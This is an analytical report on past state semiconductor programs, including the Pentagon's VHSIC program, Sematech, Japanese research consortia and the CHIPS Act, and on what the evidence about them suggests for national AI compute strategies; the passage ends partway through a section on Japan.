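# What past state semiconductor programs suggest about national AI compute strategies

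## How chips are made and what state programs try to achieve

A semiconductor chip is a piece of silicon, usually smaller than a postage stamp, that can carry billions of tiny electronic switches called transistors. Since the chip industry began around 1960, governments have paid for research, bought chips, shielded domestic chipmakers from foreign competition and, at times, kept chip technology away from rivals. Many governments now also spend public money on compute, the computing power that firms and researchers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of that spending is too recent for its results to be known. The chip programs are the closest long record of states trying to secure an expensive and fast-moving digital technology, and this report examines what they suggest about national AI compute strategies.

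The term "chip program" covers a Pentagon research contract, a Korean import barrier and a multibillion-dollar grant to a Taiwanese company in Arizona. These programs acted on different stages of chipmaking and had different purposes, so the record takes some care to interpret.

### From a design to a data center

*Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor for the US Congress, divides chip production into three broad stages: design, manufacturing, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging.

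In the design stage, engineers use specialized software to lay out and simulate a chip's network of transistors. In manufacturing, machines use light to project this layout onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then etch the pattern. They repeat the process layer by layer until the wafer holds many copies of the chip. Most technical progress comes from drawing finer lines. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) explain in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that making lines 30% narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area (0.7 times 0.7 is about one half). Some chips on each wafer fail, and engineers raise the share that works largely by running the process and correcting it, which is why economists often discuss learning by doing in this industry. In the last stage, workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, test them and seal each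 one in a protective package.

A chip factory is called a fab. A fab for the leading edge, the most advanced generation in volume production, costs more than $20 billion to build and equip, according to *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024). Until the 1980s, most chip companies designed and made their own products. In 1987, the Taiwanese government put $100 million into Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a new kind of company, called a foundry, that makes chips other firms have designed. A foundry's customers don't need their own fabs, and by 2020 four of the ten largest chip companies by revenue, including Nvidia, were "fabless."

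The most important chips for AI are accelerators, which do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs its accelerators and has foundries manufacture them. They are packaged with fast memory chips, usually from another company. Accelerators provide usable compute only after server makers mount them on boards and data center operators connect thousands of them with high-speed links and supply electricity and cooling. A country can therefore have a lot of compute without an advanced fab if it can import accelerators, and having excellent fabs does not guarantee much compute.

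### Six instruments

Governments have intervened at nearly every point along this chain. Six instruments recur in the record.

- A research consortium is a body in which competing firms pay for and share research, often with public money. Japan's Very Large Scale Integrated Circuits project of 1976 to 1979 pooled the work of domestic chipmakers so that they would not all pay for the same research. The United States borrowed the idea a decade later for its own consortium, Sematech.
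- A production subsidy covers part of the cost of building or running a fab. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US Department of Commerce awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for three fabs in Arizona, as Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, record.
- Public purchasing gives producers a customer before a private market exists. The US military bought 72% of all integrated circuits produced in 1965.
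- A protected home market keeps foreign competitors out while domestic firms get started. South Korea did this for semiconductors under its development plan for 1977 to 1981.
- In state-arranged technology transfer, a government obtains foreign know-how and passes it to domestic firms. Taiwan set up a public pilot plant in the 1970s with the American company RCA, then licensed the technology out and spun off new companies, TSMC among them.
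- An export control is a legal limit on selling a technology to named countries, firms or uses. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most sophisticated chips and of the equipment for making them.

Governments today rely mainly on subsidies. Goldberg and colleagues found 58 semiconductor policies that 17 countries adopted between 2010 and 2022, and most were grants, tax breaks, loans or state shareholdings. Older programs relied more on the other instruments, and the successful ones usually combined several. South Korea, for instance, protected its market, built an industrial estate for chip and computer makers, and founded a public research institute at about the same time.

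The terms of a subsidy also matter. GAO reports that in one recent CHIPS award, USA Rare Earth received $277 million in direct funding and gave the Commerce Department shares valued at $277 million in return. That is closer to an investment than to a gift, although the two would look the same in a simple tally of public money.

Unlike the other five, export controls cost the treasury little and act on another country's industry. They also need other countries to cooperate. The Netherlands and Japan make chipmaking machines that China could have bought instead of American ones, so the 2022 equipment controls depended on both countries adopting similar rules, which they did in 2023.

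### Five aims, which do not always agree

A government may want its firms to catch up with foreign leaders, as Japan, Korea and Taiwan did, or to stay ahead, as the United States did in the 1980s when Japanese chipmakers were gaining ground. It may want a chip supply that a war, an earthquake or a foreign government cannot cut off. It may also want jobs, or a military advantage from improving its own weapons or holding back an adversary's.

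Governments' stated goals have been mostly economic. Among the 58 policies, some of which had several goals, Goldberg and colleagues counted 38 that named growth and development, 23 international competitiveness, 10 resilience and 6 national security. National security does not appear in their data until 2018. However, officials have reasons to present a military or diplomatic purpose as an economic one, or the reverse.

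These aims call for different spending. During the chip shortage of 2021, car factories in the United States and Germany shut down because they lacked older, simpler chips, and a leading-edge fab would not have helped them. Congress therefore reserved $2 billion of the $39 billion in CHIPS manufacturing incentives for mature chips, which earn little profit and do nothing for technological leadership. Bown and Wang point to another conflict. Spreading production over more countries insures against disruption, but it can leave plants smaller and weaken the local clusters of suppliers and skilled workers that made the industry productive.

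A state program can help the chip industry without meeting its technical goals. The Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program (VHSIC) ran from 1980 to 1990, cost about a billion dollars and was meant to give the US military chips well beyond anything then in the laboratory. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) reports that it brought no major technical advance. Its main success was pushing American chipmakers toward long-term research and specialization.

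Results for weapons were worse. Halfway through the program, GAO (1985) found technical progress but significant delays in developing and demonstrating the first generation of chips. Two years after the program ended, *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992), a report by the Pentagon's Advisory Group on Electron Devices, described the silicon technology in US defense systems as "years behind internationally available commercial technology". The advisers blamed slow weapons development and outdated purchasing rules, which better research could not fix, and a habit of building special military chips outside the commercial mainstream.

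Both halves of this verdict can be disputed. The VHSIC Program Office's final report, *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), describes ten successful years whose products were steadily reaching both defense systems and commercial industry, but it is weak evidence because the office was reporting on its own work. The 1992 advisers were arguing for more money for silicon research, which gave them a reason to present a bleak view. They also complained that commercial research had become increasingly short-term, which is hard to reconcile with Blessing's claim about the program's main success. The missed military aim is the better documented of the two findings.

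### What the money changed

Even when a program has a clear aim and the plant, chips or jobs appear, the government has to ask what would have happened without its money. The part of the result that the subsidy caused is called additionality.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A chip firm receives a $100 million grant and builds a plant that costs $500 million. The ministry announces that each public dollar brought in five dollars of investment. But without the grant, the firm would have built a smaller plant for $420 million. The grant therefore caused $80 million of extra construction, or 80 cents per public dollar. The other $20 million replaced money the firm would have spent itself. If the larger plant employs 1,000 people and the smaller one would have employed 840, the grant created 160 jobs at $625,000 each. Counting all 1,000 jobs, as the ministry counted all the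 investment, would give $100,000 each.

How much of the investment is additional depends on the $420 million, which nobody can observe because the finished plant looks the same whatever the firm would have done without the grant. Economists call what would have happened without the grant the counterfactual. All $500 million is additional if the firm would have built nothing in the country, and none of it is if the firm would have built the same plant anyway. The answer can also differ between one country and the world, since a grant that draws a plant away from a neighboring country is additional for the country that pays but possibly not for the world.

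The CHIPS Act illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a subsidy caused an investment. Long before the Commerce Department announced its first award in December 2023, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron had announced new American plants, and many of the expected recipients had begun building. They might have built anyway, but the companies said publicly that they expected federal money, so the prospect of a subsidy may have prompted them to build. Consistent with this, Erten and colleagues found that chip employment in the affected counties began to rise when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in mid-2021. A simple before-and-after comparison around the 2022 law is therefore misleading, because part of the law's effect would fall in the "before" period. The finding does not settle how much the companies would have built with no law in prospect.

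When officials choose projects, they can consider whether each one needs public money. GAO lists six selection criteria for the second CHIPS funding competition, which covered materials and equipment, and one is the degree to which incentives are necessary to make a project viable in the United States. Its list for the first competition, which funded the large fabs, has no separate criterion for this, though Commerce officials told GAO that they considered estimated profits, capital costs and other incentives when setting the latest award amounts. But applicants know their own plans better than officials do, and they have good reason to say they need the money.

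Even measuring a subsidy can require assumptions about what a private investor would have done. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2019 how much support 21 large chip firms had received, partly by comparing the returns on state investment with the returns a private investor would have demanded. Goldberg and colleagues object that this presumes a private investor would have invested at all. They add that the method assesses profits year by year, although a new fab may lose money for years before it turns a profit, and that it misses firms that took public money and failed. They instead count the support governments announced, which avoids the assumption about private investors but may differ a good deal from what firms eventually received.

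### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have tried several ways to estimate what would have happened without a program, and each leaves something out. The weakest is to ask the participants. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged in the early 2000s that the chip consortium Sematech was widely seen as effective, chiefly because its members kept paying after public funding ended and foreign rivals set up similar programs. The Academies also acknowledged that there was very limited research on the consortium's actual impact.

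Comparison groups give better estimates of a program's effect. Erten and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one over the same period. They compared counties that already had chip plants with counties that had other high-tech industry, so their estimate leaves out any effect the CHIPS Act had on both groups equally. Their main data stop at the end of 2024, weeks after the Commerce Department completed its first awards for large fabs, so the estimate mostly captures what firms did in expectation of the money.

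Models can simulate how an industry would have fared without a subsidy, but they rely on assumptions that the data cannot fully check. Goldberg and colleagues model each country as having a single chip producer, and they attribute to subsidies whatever part of a country's low costs other factors don't explain. An error in measuring those factors would therefore look like a subsidy.

Since 2018 the United States has used tariffs, export controls, investment screening and subsidies in quick succession on the same industry, often on the same firms. This overlap makes the current policies hard to judge by any method, and Bown and Wang regard it, together with limited data, as a main obstacle to doing so.

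| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own judgments | Whether firms thought a program worth their time and money | What they would have done without it |
| Company data | Whether members of a program changed their research spending or sales more than other firms did | Whether joining caused the change, since firms choose to join; benefits that leaked to non-members |
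| Country histories | Which instruments a state used, in what order, and what else was present, such as foreign technology | Which of several simultaneous causes mattered |
| Economic models | The size of learning effects; a simulated industry without the subsidy | Anything independent of the model's assumptions |
| Audits | Whether the state paid, the firm met its milestones and both followed the rules | Whether the firm would have built the plant anyway |
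| Difference-in-differences studies | The change in treated places or firms relative to similar untreated ones | Effects common to both groups; results that arrive after the data end |
| Studies of export controls | Changes in trade, production and technology after a rule takes effect | How far the target country would have advanced without the rule |

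## Company data on research consortia in the United States and Japan

Company data are better suited to studying research consortia than most chip programs. Some firms in an industry join a consortium and others don't, which gives economists a comparison group, and listed companies publish their research and development spending every year. Economists have used such data to study Sematech and many Japanese consortia in a range of industries. The Sematech results are disputed, and the Japanese results are more consistent and more relevant to how a government should design a consortium.

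### How Sematech worked

Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, analyzed the proposed consortium for the Congressional Budget Office while Congress was still deciding whether to fund it. He traced the industry's trouble to manufacturing rather than design. Rivals can easily copy a better way of running a production line, whereas a new chip design earns money mainly for its owner. Firms tend to spend too little on research with large spillovers, meaning benefits to firms that did not pay for the research. Webre estimated that American chipmakers spent only $200 million to $300 million a year on improving their manufacturing technology, while their equipment suppliers spent about $500 million. The consortium's planned $250 million a year would raise the total by about a third.

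Sematech began in August 1987 with fourteen member companies, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola. Its budget was roughly $200 million a year, of which the Defense Department paid just under half. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). This favored large companies. A firm with $20 million of chip sales would have paid 5% of them, and a firm with $5 billion only 0.3%. Executives at smaller chipmakers such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues, or spare their best engineers for a year or more in Austin, Texas. Employees on loan from members made up over half of Sematech's 400 technical staff there.

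Sematech did not design or sell chips, and its members could still do any research they liked on their own. Only American-owned companies could join. At first, an equipment maker that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and Sematech licensed its knowledge only to members for two years. Equipment makers and outsiders objected loudly to the sales ban, and Sematech suspended it in late 1991, though members kept an option to buy new machines six to nine months before anyone else. Sematech later dropped the licensing rule as well.

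Sematech's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million, out of a budget of $233 million, in 1991. The purpose was to strengthen the domestic supply base. LSI Logic and Micron left the consortium in January 1992, and Harris left a year later. All three complained that Sematech was giving cash to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

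Sematech put $75 million into GCA, an American supplier of wafer steppers, but GCA closed anyway. Steppers are the machines that project a circuit pattern onto a wafer one section at a time. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, which the Washington think tank CSIS wrote after the 2022 law passed, calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) had already found that two projects with major American suppliers were running late.

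In mid-1994 Sematech announced that it would give up its annual federal grant. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang 2003) dates the end of the funding to fiscal 1996. The consortium had started working with foreign companies the year before, and in 1999 it became International Sematech, with eight American members and five foreign ones.

### Did members spend more on research, or less?

Irwin and Klenow began with two hypotheses about why a chipmaker might join, which predict opposite changes in its research spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members use the consortium to bind one another to pay for high-spillover research that each would otherwise leave to its rivals. Their research spending should rise, though by no more than the 1% of sales they pay in dues. Only the federal match and the early exclusivity rules could keep such a group together, since every firm would still prefer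 that the others paid. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members pool work that each would have done separately, so they can spend less. Irwin and Klenow argued that only commitment justifies a subsidy, because firms that save money by sharing already have an incentive to set up a consortium on their own.

They put the saving into a formula:

effective research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × total dues

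λ is the government's matching rate, which is 1 when it adds a dollar to every dollar of dues. θ is the value to a member of a dollar spent at Sematech, relative to a dollar spent in its own laboratories. Suppose that λ is 1 and 14 members of equal size each pay 1% of their sales in dues. Dues total 14% of one member's sales, and the government match doubles this to 28%. Sematech's research is then worth as much to each member as spending 28θ% of its sales in its own laboratories. A member that wants only as much effective research as before can cut its own research by that amount, so its total research spending, including dues, falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales.

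Irwin and Klenow used the 1970 to 1993 accounts of 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors, which gave 689 annual observations. Sematech members' research spending rose from an average of 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%, possibly in part because young firms with heavy research and few sales were entering the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore controlled for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and conditions that affected all firms in a given year. Membership was still associated with lower research spending, by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales depending on the period and method. Their representative estimate of 1.4 points implied that members spent 10.6% of sales on research in 1991 instead of 12%, a difference of about $300 million.

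If 28θ − 1 equals 1.4, then θ is 2.4 divided by 28, or about 0.086. A dollar spent at Sematech therefore did as much for each member as about 9 cents spent in the member's own laboratories. Because all 14 members benefited, together they saved about $1.20 of their own research spending for each dollar that Sematech spent. The government paid half of Sematech's spending, so members saved about $2.40 for each dollar of dues.

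The value of θ depends heavily on treating the members as equal firms that each paid the full 1%. Only 6 of the 14 members were in the data, and their sales averaged about $3.5 billion in 1991. Sematech's whole budget was about 6% of such a company's sales rather than 28%, and the cap on dues limited the company's payment to about 0.4%. With these figures, a fall of 1.4 points implies a θ of about 0.3. Each Sematech dollar would then have been worth 30 cents of in-house research to each of these companies, which is a high value for research that a committee of competitors chose.

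The $300 million estimate also looks large next to Webre's figures. He put the manufacturing research of all American chipmakers at $200 million to $300 million in 1987, so six companies would have saved at least as much as the whole industry had been spending on the kind of research Sematech did. This does not refute the estimate, because budgets had grown by 1991 and members could have cut other research too, but it is a reason to doubt its size.

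Profits raise a similar doubt. If members had benefited only from sharing research, their profits should have risen by about as much as their research spending fell. Irwin and Klenow found that members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to non-members', several times the research saving. Something else must have helped the members, and it may also have affected their research spending relative to sales. They warned against crediting Sematech with the industry's recovery, which coincided with a weaker dollar, a chip trade agreement with Japan, and a shift in demand from memory chips toward microprocessors, which were less exposed to Japanese competition. They found no clear effect on investment, and their productivity figures were too erratic to support a conclusion.

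### A replication that failed

Flamm and Wang obtained some of Irwin and Klenow's data and computer code and could not reproduce many of the published results. The published table had swapped two sets of columns, so results for research relative to sales appeared under research relative to assets, and vice versa. One of the main estimates was also 100 times too large, because the article printed a fall of 1.04 points where the same data gave 0.01, which is almost no effect. The companion estimate, which gave more weight to firms with more assets, still showed a fall of 1.53 points.

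Flamm and Wang then looked at the 71 companies in the sample. Only about a dozen made a broad range of chips, including all six Sematech members in the sample. Twelve others did not make semiconductors, and ten designed chips without manufacturing them, so they had little use for research on running a fab. Flamm and Wang re-estimated the effect on narrower groups of firms. They later added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998.

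| Firms compared | Change in members' research spending, points of sales, all firms counting equally | The same, larger firms counting for more |
|---|---|---|
| Original 71 firms, to 1993 | −0.01 | −1.53 |
| Broad chipmakers only, to 1993 | −0.21 | −1.29 |
| Broad and specialized chipmakers, to 1993 | −0.68 | −1.52 |
| The same plus fabless firms, to 1993 | +0.07 | −1.21 |
| Broad chipmakers only, to 1998 | +1.24 | −2.28 |
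| Broad and specialized chipmakers, to 1998 | −3.96 | −2.25 |
| The same plus fabless firms, to 1998 | −6.53 | −3.70 |

The estimates in the right-hand column are all negative, so the larger members probably did spend somewhat less on research than comparable firms. Those in the left-hand column range from a rise of more than 1 point to a fall of more than 6, and adding data made the estimates less precise. When Flamm and Wang used a method that corrects a known bias in this kind of regression, the margins of error became wide enough to include both a fall and a rise. They interpreted the results as showing that Sematech reduced members' research spending "somewhat", to the extent that anyone can believe these exercises.

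Flamm and Wang also objected to the inference that lower research spending made the subsidy unjustified. Irwin and Klenow had assumed that a dollar of Sematech research replaces a dollar of the same kind of research inside each company. Flamm and Wang pointed out that joint work can make private projects worth starting. To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose that two companies each need $60 million of preliminary research before they can spend $30 million on a product of their own, and that each product will bring in $80 million. Alone, each company would spend $90 million to earn $80 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million to earn $80 million, and total research rises from nothing to $120 million. This increase comes from cost sharing alone, without any spillovers.

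Even where sharing does reduce spending, a subsidy might be worth paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that an inventor who cannot charge every user what the invention is worth to them earns less than society gains. The savings from sharing also raise members' profits, which may draw in new companies that do their own research. And joint commitment can reduce research spending if the spillovers are small, so a fall in spending does not rule out the commitment hypothesis. Flamm and Wang argue convincingly that an estimated change in members' research budgets cannot show whether the subsidy was justified, though they do not conclude that it was.

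Evidence from firms in other consortia also suggests that joint research does not replace in-house research dollar for dollar. *Collaborative R&D*, a review of American collaborative research in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that companies have to keep doing some of the same research themselves to absorb the joint results. Small firms find this especially hard to afford. The review adds that Sematech, like most industry-led consortia, worked on a horizon of three to five years, so it did little of the long-range research for which the case for public money is usually strongest.

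### What membership was worth

Most Sematech members kept paying after the federal money stopped. This was the only thing about the consortium that Flamm and Wang were certain of, and it also impressed the National Academies. Members even paid more than before, so the consortium must have been worth its price to a substantial portion of them. Their payments are stronger evidence of its value than the satisfaction executives expressed in surveys, because the companies were spending their own money.

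The companies' decision to stay in Sematech in 1996 is evidence that they valued it, but it doesn't show whether the subsidy was necessary. Sematech may have needed public money in 1987 to bring 14 competitors together, and no longer needed it once they had learned to cooperate. Or the companies might have paid the whole cost years earlier if the government had asked them to.

Intel believed that Sematech saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and production efficiency, in return for payments of about $17 million a year. Link, Teece and Finan calculated members' rate of return on a sample of Sematech projects that had finished by April 1993. They had to rely on company estimates. According to Flamm and Wang, members had never systematically tracked the value of their membership, and Link and his colleagues entered a zero wherever a company would not guess. This probably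 made their estimate too low, although the guesses themselves are open to doubt. They did not try to measure the effect on members' research budgets or the return to society. In *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (1997), Link and Finan note that few detailed studies of the returns to members exist.

In a 1996 doctoral dissertation, Horrigan studied how companies' share prices responded when Sematech announced technical results. The announcements had a strong positive effect on members that made both chips and the computers or other systems containing them, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T. They had little effect on members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD. Horrigan also found some evidence that companies outside the consortium benefited.

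If Horrigan was right, the six consortium members in Irwin and Klenow's data were all in the group that gained little. The data excluded IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T because semiconductors were not their main business. Investors apparently expected better chipmaking to mostly benefit companies that used chips, perhaps because competition would lead chipmakers to pass the savings on in lower prices. That would be good for the economy, but much of the benefit would not appear in chipmakers' accounts.

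Interest in Sematech revived with the CHIPS Act of 2022, which created the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body partly modeled on Sematech. The CSIS review is the fullest reassessment from this period. It credits Sematech with easing long-standing friction between chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, supporting the industry's shared technology road maps, and having a structure loose enough to let managers change course without renegotiating a government contract. It also credits the 1980s effort with "a dramatic turnaround in declining U.S. chip competitiveness". The details about management are useful, but the review supports the turnaround claim with histories and participants' recollections rather than new estimates, and the other explanations that Irwin and Klenow listed remain possible. The 2003 figures, which Flamm and Wang themselves distrusted, appear to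 be the latest drawn from members' accounts.

### The Japanese model

Sources disagree about when the Very Large Scale Integrated Circuits (VLSI) project, the Japanese model for Sematech, took place and how much of it the government funded. The National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* dates the project to 1976 to 1980, with five companies taking part. It puts the government's share of the funding at 60%, which the companies had to repay if they profited from the technology. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, gives dates of 1975 to 1985 and a budget of 130 billion yen (about $591 million), 22% of it from the government. Other accounts give 1979 as the end date.

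Flamm and Wang refer to VLSI "projects" in the plural, so the longer dates probably include related work that the shorter ones omit. The choice of figures matters to anyone who treats the project as a precedent. By one set, the state supplied most of the money, as a loan that companies might never have to repay. By the other, it supplied about $130 million over a decade and industry paid nearly four fifths of the total.

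Japanese companies took the lead in the world chip market after the project, and governments in the United States, Europe and Korea copied the method. Critics question whether the project caused the lead. Flamm and Wang cite a 1992 "revisionist assessment" by the scholar Martin Fransman, and details in the National Academies chapter give some grounds for skepticism. The companies had trouble trusting one another and did most of the research in their own laboratories, not in the joint one. The project also struggled to attract their best researchers because its goal of catching up with IBM was so near-term. It may still have helped, but it didn't much resemble the image of rivals pooling their talent that impressed American officials.

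Japanese researchers rarely changed employers, so knowledge did not spread between companies through hiring as it did in the United States. Universities and public laboratories were relatively weak, and companies seldom bought one another. In *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, Sakakibara argues that joint research filled the gap. The government also encouraged joint research by offering tax breaks to research associations from 1961 and reducing its subsidies to individual firms, so a company that wanted significant public research money had to join a consortium. Sakakibara counted 237 government-sponsored consortia between 1959 and 1992, with 1,171 companies taking part.

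### Evidence from many consortia at once

One consortium with six members in the data gives an economist very little to compare, but Japan's hundreds of consortia gave Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara much more. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997; journal version 1998), they found that participating companies often spent more on research and also got more from it. Each additional project a company joined in a year raised its patents per research dollar by 4% to 8%.

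Branstetter and Sakakibara's later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), examined which consortia worked best. It covered every joint project between companies with government involvement that they could find from 1980 to 1992, and about 145 had usable data. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each project's goals to classes of patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted the patents that members and similar non-members took out in those classes before, during and after the project. As a check on quality, they also counted American patents, since a Japanese company would bother to file in the United States only for its more promising ideas.

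Consortium membership was associated with about 5% more patents in the target field when Branstetter and Sakakibara compared each company with its own usual record in that field and with outsiders over the same period. A simpler comparison, which allows for earlier patenting and research money, gives a much larger gap. In the year a consortium started, its members filed about 60% more patents in the field than outsiders did. That is too soon for joint research to have produced much, which suggests that companies already moving into a field were the ones that joined. The gap narrowed over the next several years and then widened sharply at about the time most projects ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies were holding discoveries back, because until 1990 the government assigned many of the patents from joint work to the consortium rather than to the company, so a member did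 better to wait.

The differences between consortia were larger. Branstetter and Sakakibara scored how similar members' technologies were, from 0 (no overlap in their patents) to 1 (the same mix). Companies with similar technology can more easily use one another's findings, so the score is a proxy for potential spillovers. A score 0.2 higher was associated with about 24% more American patents in the target field, even when they compared the same company across different consortia. Consortia whose members sold competing products did worse, as theory predicts, since a company gains less from cutting costs if its rivals cut theirs too. But this effect was weaker, and in the strictest test it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

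A focus on basic research mattered most for patenting. Branstetter and Sakakibara used managers' answers to rate consortia on a five-point scale from applied to basic research, and each additional point was associated with roughly 70% to 80% more patenting after the project than before. This result is less certain than the one on similar technology because it comes from only 53 consortia, and managers answered after their projects had ended or nearly ended. Budget size had little effect on patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara took this as a sign that a consortium's design matters more than its budget, but acknowledged that poor data on how members divided the money could produce the same pattern.

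Sematech partly fits this account. Its members worked on similar technology, which should have helped, but many sold competing chips and they concentrated on near-term manufacturing problems, which should have hurt. Sakakibara's 1999 paper could also reconcile Irwin and Klenow's result with the Japanese one. In data on 267 Japanese companies over 13 years, she found that firms raised their research spending when they joined consortia with technically diverse members, apparently because they had more to learn. Consortia of similar firms were more likely to reduce it. Sematech's 14 American chipmakers were close to the second type, so a modest fall in their spending fits her findings.

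Companies with similar technology get more patents out of a consortium, while companies with diverse technology put more money into research. A government's choice of members would therefore depend on whether it wants patents or more private research spending. Either way, companies that do not compete directly in product markets do at least as well on both measures.

Sakakibara surveyed senior research managers at participating companies and received 398 responses. The managers valued consortia mostly for training researchers and raising awareness of research inside the company, rather than for products. They rated the typical project a modest success and did not think consortia were critical to their competitive position. Sakakibara also found no clear link between the presence of consortia in an industry and that industry's competitiveness. The survey results fit reasonably well with a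 5% gain in patents but poorly with the idea that VLSI was one of many triumphs.

Sakakibara and Branstetter later found similar results for American consortia under the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, again with larger gains where members' technologies were close. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, reported that companies' productivity in their own robot research rose by 13% on average after they took part in Japanese robot consortia between 1993 and 2008, a larger gain than from joint research without the government. Because this figure is for robots rather than chips, and companies still chose whether to take part, it is more useful for its direction than its size.

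### Effects outside the membership

Like the county comparison for the CHIPS Act, all of these studies miss any effect a program had on both groups. Suppose that Sematech's better machines allowed members to cut their research spending by 2.4% of sales, and non-members, who bought the same machines a little later, by 1%. The comparison would show a fall of 1.4 percentage points. It would show the same fall if members had changed nothing and worried non-members had raised their spending by 1.4% of sales. Irwin and Klenow acknowledged that they could identify only the relative effect.

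Some benefits seem to have reached outsiders. Sematech paid equipment makers to develop machines that it wanted them to sell widely, and Horrigan found gains in the share prices of non-members. In Japan, companies outside a consortium also filed more patents in its field after it started, though the field may have been attracting more companies anyway. The better a consortium spreads its results, the more a comparison with non-members will understate its benefits. The early Sematech, which kept new machines from outsiders for a year, would look better by this method than the later one, even if the later one did more for the industry.

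Flamm and Wang also looked for effects on companies that supplied chipmakers with materials and equipment and had joined a parallel suppliers' consortium. These companies generally seemed to spend a little more on research than other suppliers, but the estimates were again too uncertain to rule out no effect, or even a reduction.

The government's contribution is also hard to isolate. Researchers could compare consortia that received public money with consortia that did not, but companies often keep private ones secret so that rivals don't learn where research is heading. Sakakibara identifies this as a gap in the data. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell how much of even a well-measured gain from joint research came from the subsidy.

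Research budgets and patents also do not directly measure what governments wanted from the consortia. American officials backed Sematech because they feared that U.S. weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. A consortium could save its members $300 million a year, or raise their patenting by 5%, while the country kept losing factories, and comparisons of company data between American chipmakers would not show that loss.

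## Country histories: the United States, Japan, Korea, Taiwan, China and Europe

National histories show whether a country gained or lost a chip industry, which company accounts do not. They also show what the state did first and what resources it had. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all reached the leading edge of chipmaking. China before 2014 and Western Europe spent public money on chips for decades and got less for it.

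### The United States: a first customer and forced sharing

The US federal government bought 72% of the integrated circuits produced in 1965, according to figures reprinted in *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Histories often credit the military with that whole share, but it includes purchases by the space agency NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1962 federal agencies bought nearly every integrated circuit sold, spending $4 million. By 1968 they were spending $115 million, twice as much as in 1965, but their share had fallen to 37% because commercial sales had grown ninefold in three years.

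Federal buying mattered because almost nobody else wanted integrated circuits at first. IBM, the biggest private customer of every large chipmaker in 1960, left them out of its new System/360 computers. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. The agencies paid high prices for the first units, advanced cash as work progressed and reported faults in detail. They also ordered enough chips for manufacturers' costs to fall with practice. They were also strict customers. Miller (2022) recounts in *Rewire* how the engineer in charge of the Apollo computer ordered chips from several suppliers and settled on Fairchild, then an unknown startup, because better-known companies delivered late or sent faulty parts.

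The military services funded three approaches to miniaturization, none of which led to the integrated circuit. The Army spent $26 million on one, the Navy paid for another, and the Air Force backed a third called molecular electronics. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit in 1958 without government funding, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out how to mass-produce the circuits. The Air Force then gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop Kilby's device while continuing its rival molecular electronics program.

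Historians disagree about how much credit the state deserves. Miller sees a supportive buyer that had a vast budget for accurate rockets but no other industrial policy. Brock, in *An Existential Entrepreneur*, argues that the military actively identified the obstacles to better electronics and worked on them continuously from the 1940s. Slomovic suspected that the industry would have emerged anyway, perhaps a few years later. That is a reasonable guess, but later entrants can't be used to test it, because by the time they arrived, American agencies had already proved the product.

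The Defense Department also made firms share what they knew. Under its "second source" rule, at least two companies had to be able to make any chip it bought, so the inventor had to teach a competitor. The rule was less of a burden than it sounds, since a startup could win wary customers by having an established company make its new chip too. Employ America, an advocacy group that favors industrial policy, says the department also required Bell Labs, the AT&T laboratory where the transistor was invented, to publish technical details and license its technology widely. In a 1956 antitrust settlement, AT&T agreed to license its existing patents free of charge. The military did not always favor openness, though. Bell Labs feared that officers would classify the transistor, so it told the military only a week before the public announcement.

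### Japan: one ministry at the gate

Japanese firms entered the industry in the 1950s by licensing American technology. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided which firms could sign a license, and the government then guaranteed the payments, which helped companies that were little known abroad after two decades of isolation. MITI's oversight also strengthened their bargaining position, since a foreign owner could not play Japanese bidders off against one another without the ministry noticing. MITI forced changes in favor of the Japanese side in 40% of the agreements submitted to it, according to histories that Goldberg and colleagues cite. Nobody seems to have estimated the value of those changes.

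Japan combined its license controls with a closed market. It put sizable tariffs on American chips and made it hard for American firms to build fabs in the country, so an American chipmaker that wanted income from Japan often had little to sell except its know-how.

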